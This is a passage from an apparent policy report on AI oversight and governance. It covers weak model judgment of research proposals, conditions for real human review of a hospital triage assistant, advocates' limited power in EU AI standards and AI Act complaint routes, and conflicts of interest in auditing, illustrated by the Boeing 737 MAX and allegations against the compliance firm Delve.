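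Researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with the chosen answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the lowest scored about 41%. Guessing would give 50%. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. Baig and colleagues report that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

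Two of the models' faults would matter in an audit. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so an auditor who asked only once could get an answer that depended on which document came first. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on 18 pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points. A model with this bias might overrate a safety case that addresses every heading in a framework but argues badly under each one.

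The comparison with people, 77% against 60%, is less clear than it looks. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments while the models had not. A co-author agreed that a fairer conclusion would compare models with pairs of researchers after discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which is too little for a considered opinion. The chosen answers are also preferences, and a model that disagrees with them may occasionally be right.

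Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion combined with strong confidence raised agreement to 68%, and the larger score gap raised it to 77%. Some of the early disagreements arose only because one person had misread the text. One busy expert's sign-off therefore adds little to an AI's conclusion that a developer's safeguards are adequate. Two experts should each reach a view before they see the AI's conclusion, then compare their reasons.

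Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is less directly relevant to audits. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project on older models, found them poor at predicting how quickly papers would gain citations, though the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of quality. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. This tested the models' ability to do work, which is often much stronger than their ability to judge it.

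### Is the nurse a real reviewer?

The failures above suggest five conditions that a human review must meet to change an outcome. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked accurate information, Purolea's owner lacked the competence to see what the AI had left out, and the MHRA's inspectors lacked time. An assessor who could not refuse a certificate would lack authority. Reviewers must also be able to use their authority without being penalised, or it will be only nominal. The AI Act deals expressly with information, competence and authority, but leaves time and protection from penalties to the deployer.

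Suppose a nurse works the night shift at the hospital with the triage assistant. A woman of 82 arrives and says she feels tired and a little breathless, which is how heart attacks often present in older women. The assistant ranks her ninth of fourteen patients.

| Condition | What the nurse needs | What would show that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The patient's answers and vital signs beside the ranking, and a warning that the assistant is less accurate for older patients | The screen shows only a number |
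| Competence | Training in triage, and regular practice at ranking patients without the assistant | New nurses have never triaged unaided |
| Time | Enough minutes per patient to form an independent view | Nurses accept most rankings within seconds |
| Authority to stop | Power to move a patient up at once, and someone on duty who can switch the assistant off | Changes wait for a manager who is asleep |
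| No penalty for stopping | Equal effort to accept or override, and no target for agreement | The hospital ranks nurses by how often they override |

Say the nurse is well trained and the screen shows the patient's answers. About 90 patients come through in a twelve-hour shift, so the nurse has eight minutes for each, and also has to take blood pressure, give pain relief and answer relatives. The nurse can accept a ranking without doing anything but has to write an explanation to change one, and the department circulates a monthly list of override rates.

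This nurse has the necessary information and competence but too little time, and may be penalized for disagreeing with the assistant. An override takes two minutes that the next patient needs and may lead a manager to question it. Agreeing takes no extra time and causes the nurse no trouble unless the patient collapses. The hospital could fix much of this in a week by replacing the written explanation with a single click, dropping the list, and asking nurses to record their own priority for older patients before the assistant's ranking appears. The last change also takes time, so the hospital may need another nurse at the desk or a shorter list of patients to check.

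The authority to correct a single case is separate from the authority to turn the system off. The nurse can protect the 82-year-old by moving her to the front of the queue. But if the nurse notices that the assistant has underrated four older patients since midnight, the problem is the system, perhaps after an update, and moving patients one at a time will not protect those whom colleagues see. Someone on every shift must be able to turn the assistant off and return to ordinary triage. If that is the nurse, the hospital should put that authority in writing and rehearse the shutdown.

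The hospital can't tell from override rates whether the arrangement works, because a rate near zero could mean either that the assistant is excellent or that nobody is checking it. It can find out by running a simulation with realistic patients and the usual interruptions, and planting some rankings that experienced doctors agree are wrong. If the nurses catch four in ten of these errors, the hospital's risk assessment should assume that six in ten will get through. The hospital should also tell the vendor, which may have assumed that nurses would catch nearly all of them. If such an error later reaches a real patient, an investigator should start with the people who knew the figure and kept the assistant running.

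## Affected-party advocates: who speaks for the people exposed

An affected party is a person whose interests an AI system affects, whether or not they use it. For example, an 82-year-old woman in an emergency department has more at stake in the AI triage assistant than the nurse, the vendor or the hospital, though she will never use it. An affected-party advocate, such as a patients' association, trade union or consumer body, speaks for people like her when someone writes a standard, audits a system or contests a result.

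User representatives, by contrast, speak for the people who buy or operate the system. Nurses want a clear screen and few false alarms, while a patient might accept more false alarms if fewer heart attacks went unnoticed. One organisation can do both jobs. A nurses' union represents users when it comments on the screen, and affected people when it objects to a monthly list of who overrode the assistant.

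An expert on rights knows the law or the research but may represent nobody. The European standards committee on AI, JTC 21, is drafting a standard on the knowledge, skills and attitudes that professional AI ethicists need, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). An ethicist could meet all its requirements without any patient having chosen them as a representative.

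A whistleblower is an insider who discloses information an organisation has hidden, like the employee who revealed the skipped hacking tests. They need no mandate either, because what matters is whether the disclosure is true. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. Advocates rarely have inside information, so they depend on what others disclose.

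### A seat without a vote

An advocate who takes part in drafting can change a requirement before any system has to meet it. The chapter on *Transparency and stakeholder participation* in *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) requires the European standards organisations to encourage and facilitate the "effective participation" of consumer, environmental and social groups, and of small businesses, starting when new work is proposed.

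The EU funds four organisations for this purpose, known as Annex III organisations after the part of the regulation that sets their funding conditions. The European Commission described their role in AI standards in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The grants in the table are yearly averages for all their work on standards, not only AI.

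| Organisation | Speaks for | Average EU grant per year | Part in the AI committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness; active in several working groups |
| Small Business Standards | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |

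Small Business Standards represents implementers rather than the people exposed, because many of the firms it speaks for will have to meet these standards. It also has the largest grant and the most influential post. Small firms have good reason to want a voice against large ones, but patients cannot count on them to argue for stricter requirements.

The four organisations can attend meetings and comment on drafts. CEN and CENELEC also give the consumer, environmental and worker bodies a right to submit a formal Opinion if they have signed a partnership agreement. None of the four can vote. The national standards bodies vote, and each first agrees a position in a "mirror committee" of national stakeholders (Small Business Standards, 2024). A patients' association that wants to influence a vote must therefore also work at national level, where it may struggle to find help. Of 14 member states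 that answered the questions in Small Business Standards' *Annexes survey results* (2024), eight had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part.

Anyone in a member country can also comment on a draft during public enquiry through the national standards body, without joining it, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). By then the committee has usually settled the document's structure, so it is easier for an outsider to correct a clause than to add a missing subject.

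### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people who claimed on LinkedIn or other public pages to sit on JTC 21. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) came from civil society.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so the result helps its cause, but it published its method and acknowledged that the list was incomplete. It saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports membership online. That seems too confident, since a consultant who sells advice on AI standards has more reason to advertise membership than a trade union official does.

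The committee's task group on inclusiveness surveyed participants in spring 2025 and received 146 responses from 195 eligible people. The European Commission used the results to tell the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission was answering a complaint about its own conduct, and by combining the four groups it hid how many of these people speak for anyone affected. An "independent" may be a self-employed consultant with undisclosed clients. Another 49 people did not respond, so if just over half of the respondents belonged to those four groups, the share among all 195 could be anywhere from about 38% to 63%.

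The two counts are closer than they look. By Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, 45% of members come from outside companies and consultancies, so reclassifying a few consultants as "independent" would turn one result into the other. In January 2025, the Commission told the group that industry "still represents the majority of participants". Outsiders cannot determine which count is right, because the committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliations without consent.

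Civil society has even less representation on some of the national committees that decide the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society accounted for two of the 89 members of the British committee and 4% of the French one. An officer of a national committee told the group that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

### What taking part is like

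Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards. One, from a non-profit organisation, waited nine months for access to documents. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation said that gathering members' comments and attending meetings was a full-time job. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. A large company can join the national body in every country where it has an office. One expert described watching people from seven countries make the same point and realising that they all had the same line manager.

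A campaign group chose these interviewees and several spoke anonymously, so their accounts show that the obstacles exist but not how common they are. Working groups decide by consensus, and in the same interviews the few civil society members who take part also said they were improving the protection of fundamental rights.

The definition of risk shows what advocates can win or lose. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as a threat to the organisation, so a company could weigh harm to a patient against its own lost profit. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody had challenged this definition at international level until the European work began. JTC 21's draft on risk management now covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, with explicit consideration of vulnerable people. The Commission had also objected to the ISO/IEC approach, so the change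 was not due to advocates alone. But the Annex III organisations have no automatic seat on the international committee, which may help explain why the definition lasted so long there.

Corporate Europe Observatory took its objections to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the minutes, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission replied that its rules for expert groups would not work here, because a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies whose technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a good argument against a ban but not against disclosure, since the committee could include those companies' engineers and still publish their affiliations. The Commission also opposed releasing minutes and experts' contributions, arguing that they are not part of EU law and so are not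 covered by the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on access to harmonised standards, and that disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It said that it held no record of experts' affiliations, and that someone would have to assess how publishing the committee's membership would affect the two bodies' business model.

In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished harmonised standards but not on access to minutes or lists of participants. On 25 November, the Ombudsman found no maladministration and suggested ways to encourage the standards bodies to be more open (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). After sixteen months, a well-organised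 advocate had obtained a detailed public explanation and these suggestions, neither of which obliges the committee to publish any participants' names.

### Audits and the people a system has harmed

Auditors have long agreed that they should talk to people whom AI systems harm. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini mapped the emerging field of algorithm auditing. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations working in it or in closely related areas, collected 152 responses to an anonymous survey and interviewed ten leading practitioners. They found that auditors supported involving affected people more often than they actually involved them, and recommended that auditors directly include the people most likely to be harmed. They also called for standard ways to report harmful incidents, and for telling people when an algorithm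 helps to decide about them.

The study came from the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation that Buolamwini founded, and people who answer a survey about auditing probably care about it more than most. Both factors could inflate the reported support for participation, but they also make its rarity in practice more striking, because even a sympathetic sample had seldom achieved it.

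Later rules have changed this little. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law on automated hiring tools. An independent auditor must calculate how often a tool selects candidates of each sex and race, but need not speak to any candidate. The calculation omits age and disability, which a group representing older or disabled applicants would surely have raised. When Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found published audits from 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the other 373 may have been complying, but applicants could not tell.

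In December 2025, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a guide to assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights. According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the guide asks organisations to involve people who may be affected, or others who can represent them, before a system goes into use.

The most recent comparison, *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, July 2026), reviews ten governance instruments, including the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, certification schemes and company toolkits. The reviewers used the published documents to rate each instrument as strong, partial or absent on several dimensions. They rated only UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, with its assessment tools, as strong on legitimacy among stakeholders. They rated seven instruments as partial, and a safety benchmark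 and the company toolkits as absent. The reviewers concluded that the people most affected have the least voice. They singled out UNESCO's participatory method as the only exception, but it did not turn what communities said into measures that a certifier could check.

The review's publisher, the Digital Trust Council, promotes independent certification, and the review's authors benefit from finding gaps that a new scheme could fill. Desk research also cannot show whether an auditor consulted people when no rule required it. Still, readers can easily check the finding about voice against the documents. The audit of the triage vendor under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, centres on staff, procedures and records, and the auditor could complete it without hearing from any patients.

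A patients' association could ask for that audit to include test cases in which an older woman describes a heart attack as tiredness. It could also choose the groups for which the vendor must report separate results, then read the results and record any remaining objections. A vendor will want the association to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but an advocate who cannot tell patients what the audit found can hardly be accountable to them. The contract should therefore let the association publish its objections, even if the test data stay secret.

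### Contesting a result

Even a good audit mainly measures averages, which can miss a wrong done to one person. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026), a purely conceptual paper, gives the example of a hiring tool that recommends applicants from every group at the same rate but gives them no way to correct a mistake.

Suppose the 82-year-old woman stays ninth in the queue and nobody treats her heart attack for two hours. She survives, and her daughter asks a patients' association for help. They have five possible channels.

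The association can complain to the body that certified the vendor's management system. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the body must acknowledge the complaint, confirm that it concerns a client it has certified, and refer a valid complaint to the vendor. It then examines whether the vendor's management system was effective. Someone with no earlier involvement must make or approve the decision, and the body must tell the association when the process ends. The body may audit the vendor at short notice and suspend the certificate. It may also find that the system worked, because the vendor had recorded the weakness for older patients and a manager had accepted it. The association has no right of appeal, but it could take the matter to the scheme owner or the accreditation body.

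**Article 27 of the AI Act** requires public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists. The hospital would have to describe how and how often it will use the assistant, which groups it may affect, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what will happen if harm occurs, including its arrangements for complaints. It would then have to send the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. A recital says that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, so the hospital may invite the association but need not. If the hospital is a public authority, it must also put a summary of the results in an EU database.

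Article 86 lets the woman ask the hospital to explain the assistant's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. She must show that the hospital relied on the output of a listed high-risk system, and that the decision significantly affected her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A place in a queue is an unusual kind of decision, and the hospital might argue that the nurse made it, but the woman has the better argument because the nurse accepted the ranking. The explanation could be valuable if it reveals that the hospital knew about the weakness.

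Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The association can therefore complain in its own name, without finding a patient willing to come forward. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. It can investigate, demand documents and order the vendor to correct the assistant, but Article 85 does not oblige it to reach a decision on each complaint. EU data protection law is stronger because it lets a complainant go to court if the authority does nothing for three months.

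Article 77 allows public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as a national equality body, to obtain documentation kept under the Act when they need it for their work. If the documents don't show whether discrimination occurred, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. In November 2025 the Commission proposed sending document requests through that authority too, which would spare companies duplicate requests but add a step. The association cannot use Article 77 itself, but it can give the equality body a file of cases in which older patients waited too long. A test that confirmed the pattern would be far better evidence than anything the association could collect.

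| Channel | Who may use it | What they can obtain | What they cannot obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification body | Anyone | An examination, notice of the outcome and perhaps suspension of the certificate | The audit file or compensation |
| Article 27 | Outsiders have no right to take part | A summary, if the deployer is a public authority | The full assessment or a veto |
| Article 86 | The person subject to the decision | An explanation from the deployer | A new decision |
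| Article 85 | Any person or organisation | Consideration by the authority | A guaranteed ruling or compensation |
| Article 77 | Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | Documents and a technical test | Compensation for the person harmed |

The EU has postponed Article 27, along with other high-risk duties, until December 2027. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied the other three articles from August 2026, but they will be of limited use until the duties they help to enforce take effect.

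The woman cannot get compensation through any of the five channels. She would have to sue for it under ordinary medical negligence or product liability law. Designated consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act, though a public hospital might argue that its patients are not consumers. An explanation under Article 86 costs little and may show whom to sue, so the association should probably start by requesting one and complain to the authority at the same time.

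### Who authorised the advocate?

ETUC can base its claim to represent workers on its member unions, whose own members elect their leaders. Regulation 1025/2012 similarly requires each of the three consumer, environmental and social bodies to have a mandate from national organisations in at least two-thirds of EU member states. Those mandates come from other organisations, and the people being represented have usually never heard of the body that speaks for them. Emergency patients are even harder to organise, because most of them were not patients the day before. Children, whom the 5Rights Foundation represents on the committee, cannot authorise anyone in the ordinary sense.

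Requiring advocates to have formal authorisation from the people they speak for would leave those who most need an advocate without one. It is more useful to ask whether an advocate can say whom it consulted and who pays it, and whether the people it speaks for could disown it. A patients' association that surveyed 300 recent emergency patients has a better claim to speak about triage than a larger charity that asked no one. Where a model could cause a catastrophe, the affected party is the general public. No association can plausibly claim a mandate from everyone, and elected legislators and public officials come closest to having one.

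Affected groups also disagree with one another. When the hospital in the earlier example retrained the assistant, the change helped older patients at the expense of feverish children. Such conflicts are unavoidable in a queue, because moving one patient up moves another down. Patients may also want nurses to check every ranking, while the nurses' union objects to the workload. If a committee or auditor asks "civil society" for one agreed position, the best-funded group will probably write it. Committees and auditors should let each group state its own case, and should record where the groups disagree. Someone with authority over the policy then has to choose, and should explain the decision to the groups that lost.

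### Consultation without power

Some advocates doubt that they should take part in standard-setting at all. ETUC's Giorgi accepts that technical details belong in standards but told Corporate Europe Observatory that "you can't give [decisions about] fundamental rights to private organisations". The EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, an opinion from the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and civil society, similarly argues that standards should not cover working conditions or collective bargaining. Taking part can also give a committee legitimacy it has not earned. If ANEC loses an argument about how much bias is acceptable, consumer representatives will still have sat on the committee that wrote the standard.

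If advocates stay away, however, companies will write the same clause without hearing an objection. Consultation seems worthwhile when those in power must answer each objection with reasons. Standards committees already do much of this. JTC 21's draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments during its public enquiry, and the project editor prepared a proposed response to them. Publishing those responses would let patients see which of their concerns the committee rejected and why. In Bovens's terms, advocates could then question the committee and judge its answers, but they still could not impose consequences.

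*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, asks for adequate public funding and the right to chair a technical committee. Chairing a committee or being guaranteed a second review of a contested clause would probably help advocates more than a vote each, since more than thirty national bodies would also be voting.

Industry mainly objects that broad participation slows standards work. More participants submit more comments, and the committee has to resolve each one before it can claim consensus. Delay also hurts the people advocates represent. The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties, so patients will wait longer for those protections.

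JTC 21's record offers only limited support for this objection. The quality management draft failed its first vote in January 2026, and experts filed more than 400 requests to reconsider how the committee had handled comments on risk management, but no published figures show who was responsible. According to ETUC, the Commission has blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that a dispute over adopting ISO/IEC 42001, as large American companies wanted, delayed the quality management draft by more than a year. If civil society supplies around a tenth of the members, it is unlikely to be the main cause of the delays. Some in industry also doubt that the present balance is right. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) lists unequal influence in the committees among the problems facing AI providers, and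 highlights startups as a particular concern. Its lead author runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association.

In November 2025 JTC 21 adopted a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. A company with ten experts can meet a two-week deadline by dividing up the draft, but an advocate with one expert has to skip some clauses. If the EU wants faster standards without losing advocates' objections, it will have to pay for more people to read the drafts.

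## Overlapping roles: when one body checks its own work

When few people are qualified, the same people often take on several roles. Roles overlap when one body holds two of the six roles for the same standard, system or organisation. For example, a company might write a requirement and also judge who meets it. A firm that advises one vendor and audits another has no overlap in this sense, although it may be reluctant to criticise methods it sells elsewhere.

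Overlapping roles can do harm in three ways. One is self-review, which means judging one's own work. Suppose a consultant writes the triage vendor's procedure for testing accuracy by age group and forgets to set a minimum number of patients over 80. If the same consultant audits the vendor a year later, they will probably miss the gap again because they already believe the procedure is complete. This can happen even if the consultant is honest and has nothing to gain.

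Financial dependence means relying for income on someone who wants a particular answer. A financially dependent auditor sees the gap but fears losing the client by reporting it. Gujarat's pollution auditors were in this position because the plants they inspected chose and paid them.

The third harm is capture of the requirements, in which the organisations that must meet a standard gain control over its contents. If vendors dominated the committee, they could agree that a test with fourteen older patients is enough. An independent and competent auditor would then correctly pass the vendor. Capture is hard to detect from a certificate, because every check after the standard is drafted works as it should.

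Each harm needs a different remedy. Replacing the consultant with a new auditor would end the self-review, but the new auditor might depend on the vendor's fees just as much. Neither an independent auditor nor a fixed fee would strengthen a requirement that vendors had weakened.

### The bar on auditing one's own advice

The clearest rule on self-review is in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bans bodies that certify management systems from providing consultancy on them. European Accreditation's *Question 41.1 Impartiality, Cl. 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, a published query to the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, quotes the standard's definition of consultancy as taking part in establishing, implementing or maintaining a management system. This includes writing a client's manual and giving specific advice on how to set up the system. The ban also covers the rest of the certification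 body's legal entity and any organisation the body controls.

The two-year wait before certification applies in two situations. If a certification body has done internal audits for a client, it should not certify the same system for at least two years, according to slides from IAS (2021), an American accreditation body. The wait also applies when the client has received advice from a separate organisation that has a relationship with the certification body, such as a business partner. It does not allow a certification body to advise a client itself and then certify it two years later. The standard calls the wait a "recognized mitigation", so it reduces the threat to impartiality without necessarily removing it.

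Freelance auditors are a harder case. European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* describes certification bodies that hire auditors on individual contracts, most of whom also work as consultants. European Accreditation's *Question 37.13 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* raises the case of contracted auditors who also have jobs at certified companies, often as quality managers. A freelancer who advised the triage vendor in March should not audit it in October, but it is less clear whether the certification body may send a different auditor, who might be reluctant to fault a colleague's work. A cautious body would apply the two-year wait.

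Some rules for certifying products rely on judgment instead of a fixed period. Under *C.2.1 Management of impartiality*, which covers the certification of packers, a body should not certify a product if its relationship with the packer's consultant poses an "unacceptable threat" to its impartiality. Judgment may suit AI better, because what matters is whether the consultant's advice is still in use. In two years the triage vendor could release twenty-four versions of its assistant and still use the testing procedure that the consultant wrote.

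### Which roles can one body combine?

Accredia (2016), Italy's accreditation body, drew up a table of conflicts in certification. The table labels the risk in each conflict, for example as "own interest" or "self-assessment", and rates how acceptable it is. The matrix below takes a similar approach to the fifteen possible pairs of the six roles. No standard covers every pair, so several verdicts extend existing rules by analogy.

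| Pair of roles | May one body hold both? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maintainer and implementer | With safeguards | Implementers know what is feasible, but could weaken the requirements; others need a real say |
| Standard maintainer and policy owner | With safeguards | A developer may write its own framework if an outsider judges whether it is adequate |
| Standard maintainer and auditor | With safeguards | The author knows the text but may hide its faults; someone else should hear appeals |
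| Standard maintainer and human reviewer | Yes | Knowing the intent of a requirement helps, provided the reviewer took no part in the audit |
| Standard maintainer and advocate | Yes | Advocates join committees to change requirements, and must stay free to object in public |
| Implementer and policy owner | Yes | The policy owner works inside the implementer, but should not be the person who wants the release |
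| Implementer and auditor | No | Internal audits are useful, but cannot support a claim of independence |
| Implementer and human reviewer | With safeguards | A hospital may employ the nurses who oversee its system; a vendor may not review its own certificate |
| Implementer and advocate | No | The implementer saves money when affected people ask for less |
| Policy owner and auditor | No | The auditor would be judging their own rules and exceptions |
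| Policy owner and human reviewer | With safeguards | The policy owner may check individual cases, but not exceptions that they granted |
| Policy owner and advocate | No | An advocate must be free to condemn the policy |
| Auditor and human reviewer | With safeguards | One firm may do both if different people do the audit and the review |
| Auditor and advocate | With safeguards | A campaign group may investigate and publish, but should not issue certificates |
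| Human reviewer and advocate | With safeguards | A patient representative may sit on a review panel, but should not decide a case they have campaigned on |

Whether an overlap is acceptable sometimes depends on whether the "body" is a person or an organisation. A certification firm can assign the audit and the review to two employees so that no one reviews their own work, but the firm still depends on the client.

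### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of an implementer's staff doing an auditor's work is in commercial aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States. According to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a report by Congress's research service, Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate part of that work to manufacturers' employees. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which gave manufacturers more authority over approvals. Boeing employees known as authorized representatives checked designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

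The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. They examined only Boeing's programme, so their findings may not apply to other manufacturers.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS read only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

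The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

The committee documented four instances in which authorized representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests:

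- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Four representatives knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In June 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to the plan.
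- In 2016 a representative questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated MCAS activation, and what faulty sensor data would do. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.
- In 2017 and 2018 Boeing knowingly delivered aircraft on which an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work. A representative who knew this took no action to inform the FAA.

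Not all of this broke the rules. For instance, Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, though the committee argued that it should have had one.

The FAA also missed information in other ways. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

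The representatives had the expertise that delegation is meant to use. One of them identified the central problem more than two years before the first crash, but told only Boeing. Pressure and fear of reporting it may explain why. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People who felt pressure may have been more likely to reply, or more afraid to reply, so the true share could be lower or higher.

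The FAA had already tried telling people to be impartial in a settlement that took effect in January 2016, in which Boeing agreed that the two most senior people in its delegated unit would "not advocate" for the company. Boeing also paid $12 million to resolve 13 enforcement investigations, many over its failure to correct known problems. Boeing's survey came later that year, so the promise had not removed the pressure on the staff below those two.

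FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor, on the MAX and at least one other aircraft. In a later survey of the FAA's aircraft certification staff, 56% said outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety. The committee called the outcome "regulatory capture". Boeing gained influence over how the FAA applied its requirements, which can weaken a standard as much as if the company had written it.

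### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act repealed two 2018 provisions that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. It also deleted an instruction to "delegate fully" to manufacturers the functions listed in their procedures manuals, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

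Under the new rules, the FAA approves or rejects each representative a manufacturer selects. The U.S. Code lets a manufacturer use a representative for up to 30 days while the FAA decides, but only if the FAA is satisfied with the manufacturer's systems for ensuring reliable decisions. The FAA must also appoint safety advisors who stay in contact with representatives throughout certification, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*. Supervisors who put undue pressure on representatives can face civil penalties. Congress also ordered an independent review of Boeing's delegated unit.

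The U.S. Code (*49 USC 44742*) defines interference to include threats, harassment, and giving representatives other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. A manufacturer could therefore break the law by making the engineer who checks a system also responsible for delivering it on time.

The reform did not end the overlap, because manufacturers still employ the people who check their aircraft. The safety advisors are probably the reform's most useful part, since a representative who doubts a sensor can now call someone at the FAA. Penalties depend on someone reporting the pressure, which 29% of respondents had feared to do. The U.S. Congress' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* also has a section on disclosing safety-critical information, which matters because the FAA should not have to rely only on a representative's courage to learn of a result like the ten-second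 test.

### The allegations against Delve

Roles can also overlap when a company that prepares its customers for an audit helps write the result. Delve is a startup that sells AI-powered software for compliance with SOC 2 and privacy laws. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused it of generating identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of security controls and outsourcing certification to unaccredited firms overseas, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Several customers, including the software company Lovable, announced they were moving to competitors.

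Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. It also denies being an auditor. In a reply that Infinity Compliance quotes, the company wrote, "We have never signed an audit report," and said that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports.

The allegations come from an anonymous source and Delve denies them, so they are not established. Delve's reply about templates is plausible, because two honest reports may describe the same test in the same words. Its reply about signatures is less reassuring. If a software company drafted the conclusions and an auditor signed them without examining the evidence, the auditor's independence would give the buyer no assurance. Investigators could settle this by comparing the dates on the draft conclusions with those on the auditors' own working papers. Before relying on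 any report, a buyer can ask who wrote the findings and which original records the auditor opened.

### The UK regulator's warning

An auditor can also drift into giving advice. Auditors once sampled a few receipts from a warehouse, but their software can now analyse far more of a client's data, and managers ask for the results. In Accounting Today's *New technology means new ethical dilemmas for accountants*, a regulator describes the risk of "scope creep", in which an auditor gives a little more detail each year until it is doing part of management's job without realising.

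On 16 November 2026 the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, published guidance on this problem. Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, reports that it covers both passing insights to a client and giving the client access to the technology. The guidance explains existing requirements and adds no new ones. It describes four threats:

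- A management threat arises when an auditor effectively helps to run the company.
- A self-review threat arises when an auditor may later have to judge the results of its own work.
- A self-interest threat arises when, for example, an auditor seems to be demonstrating its technology as a "basis for winning future work".
- A familiarity threat arises when an auditor grows too close to managers, or would look too close to an informed outsider.

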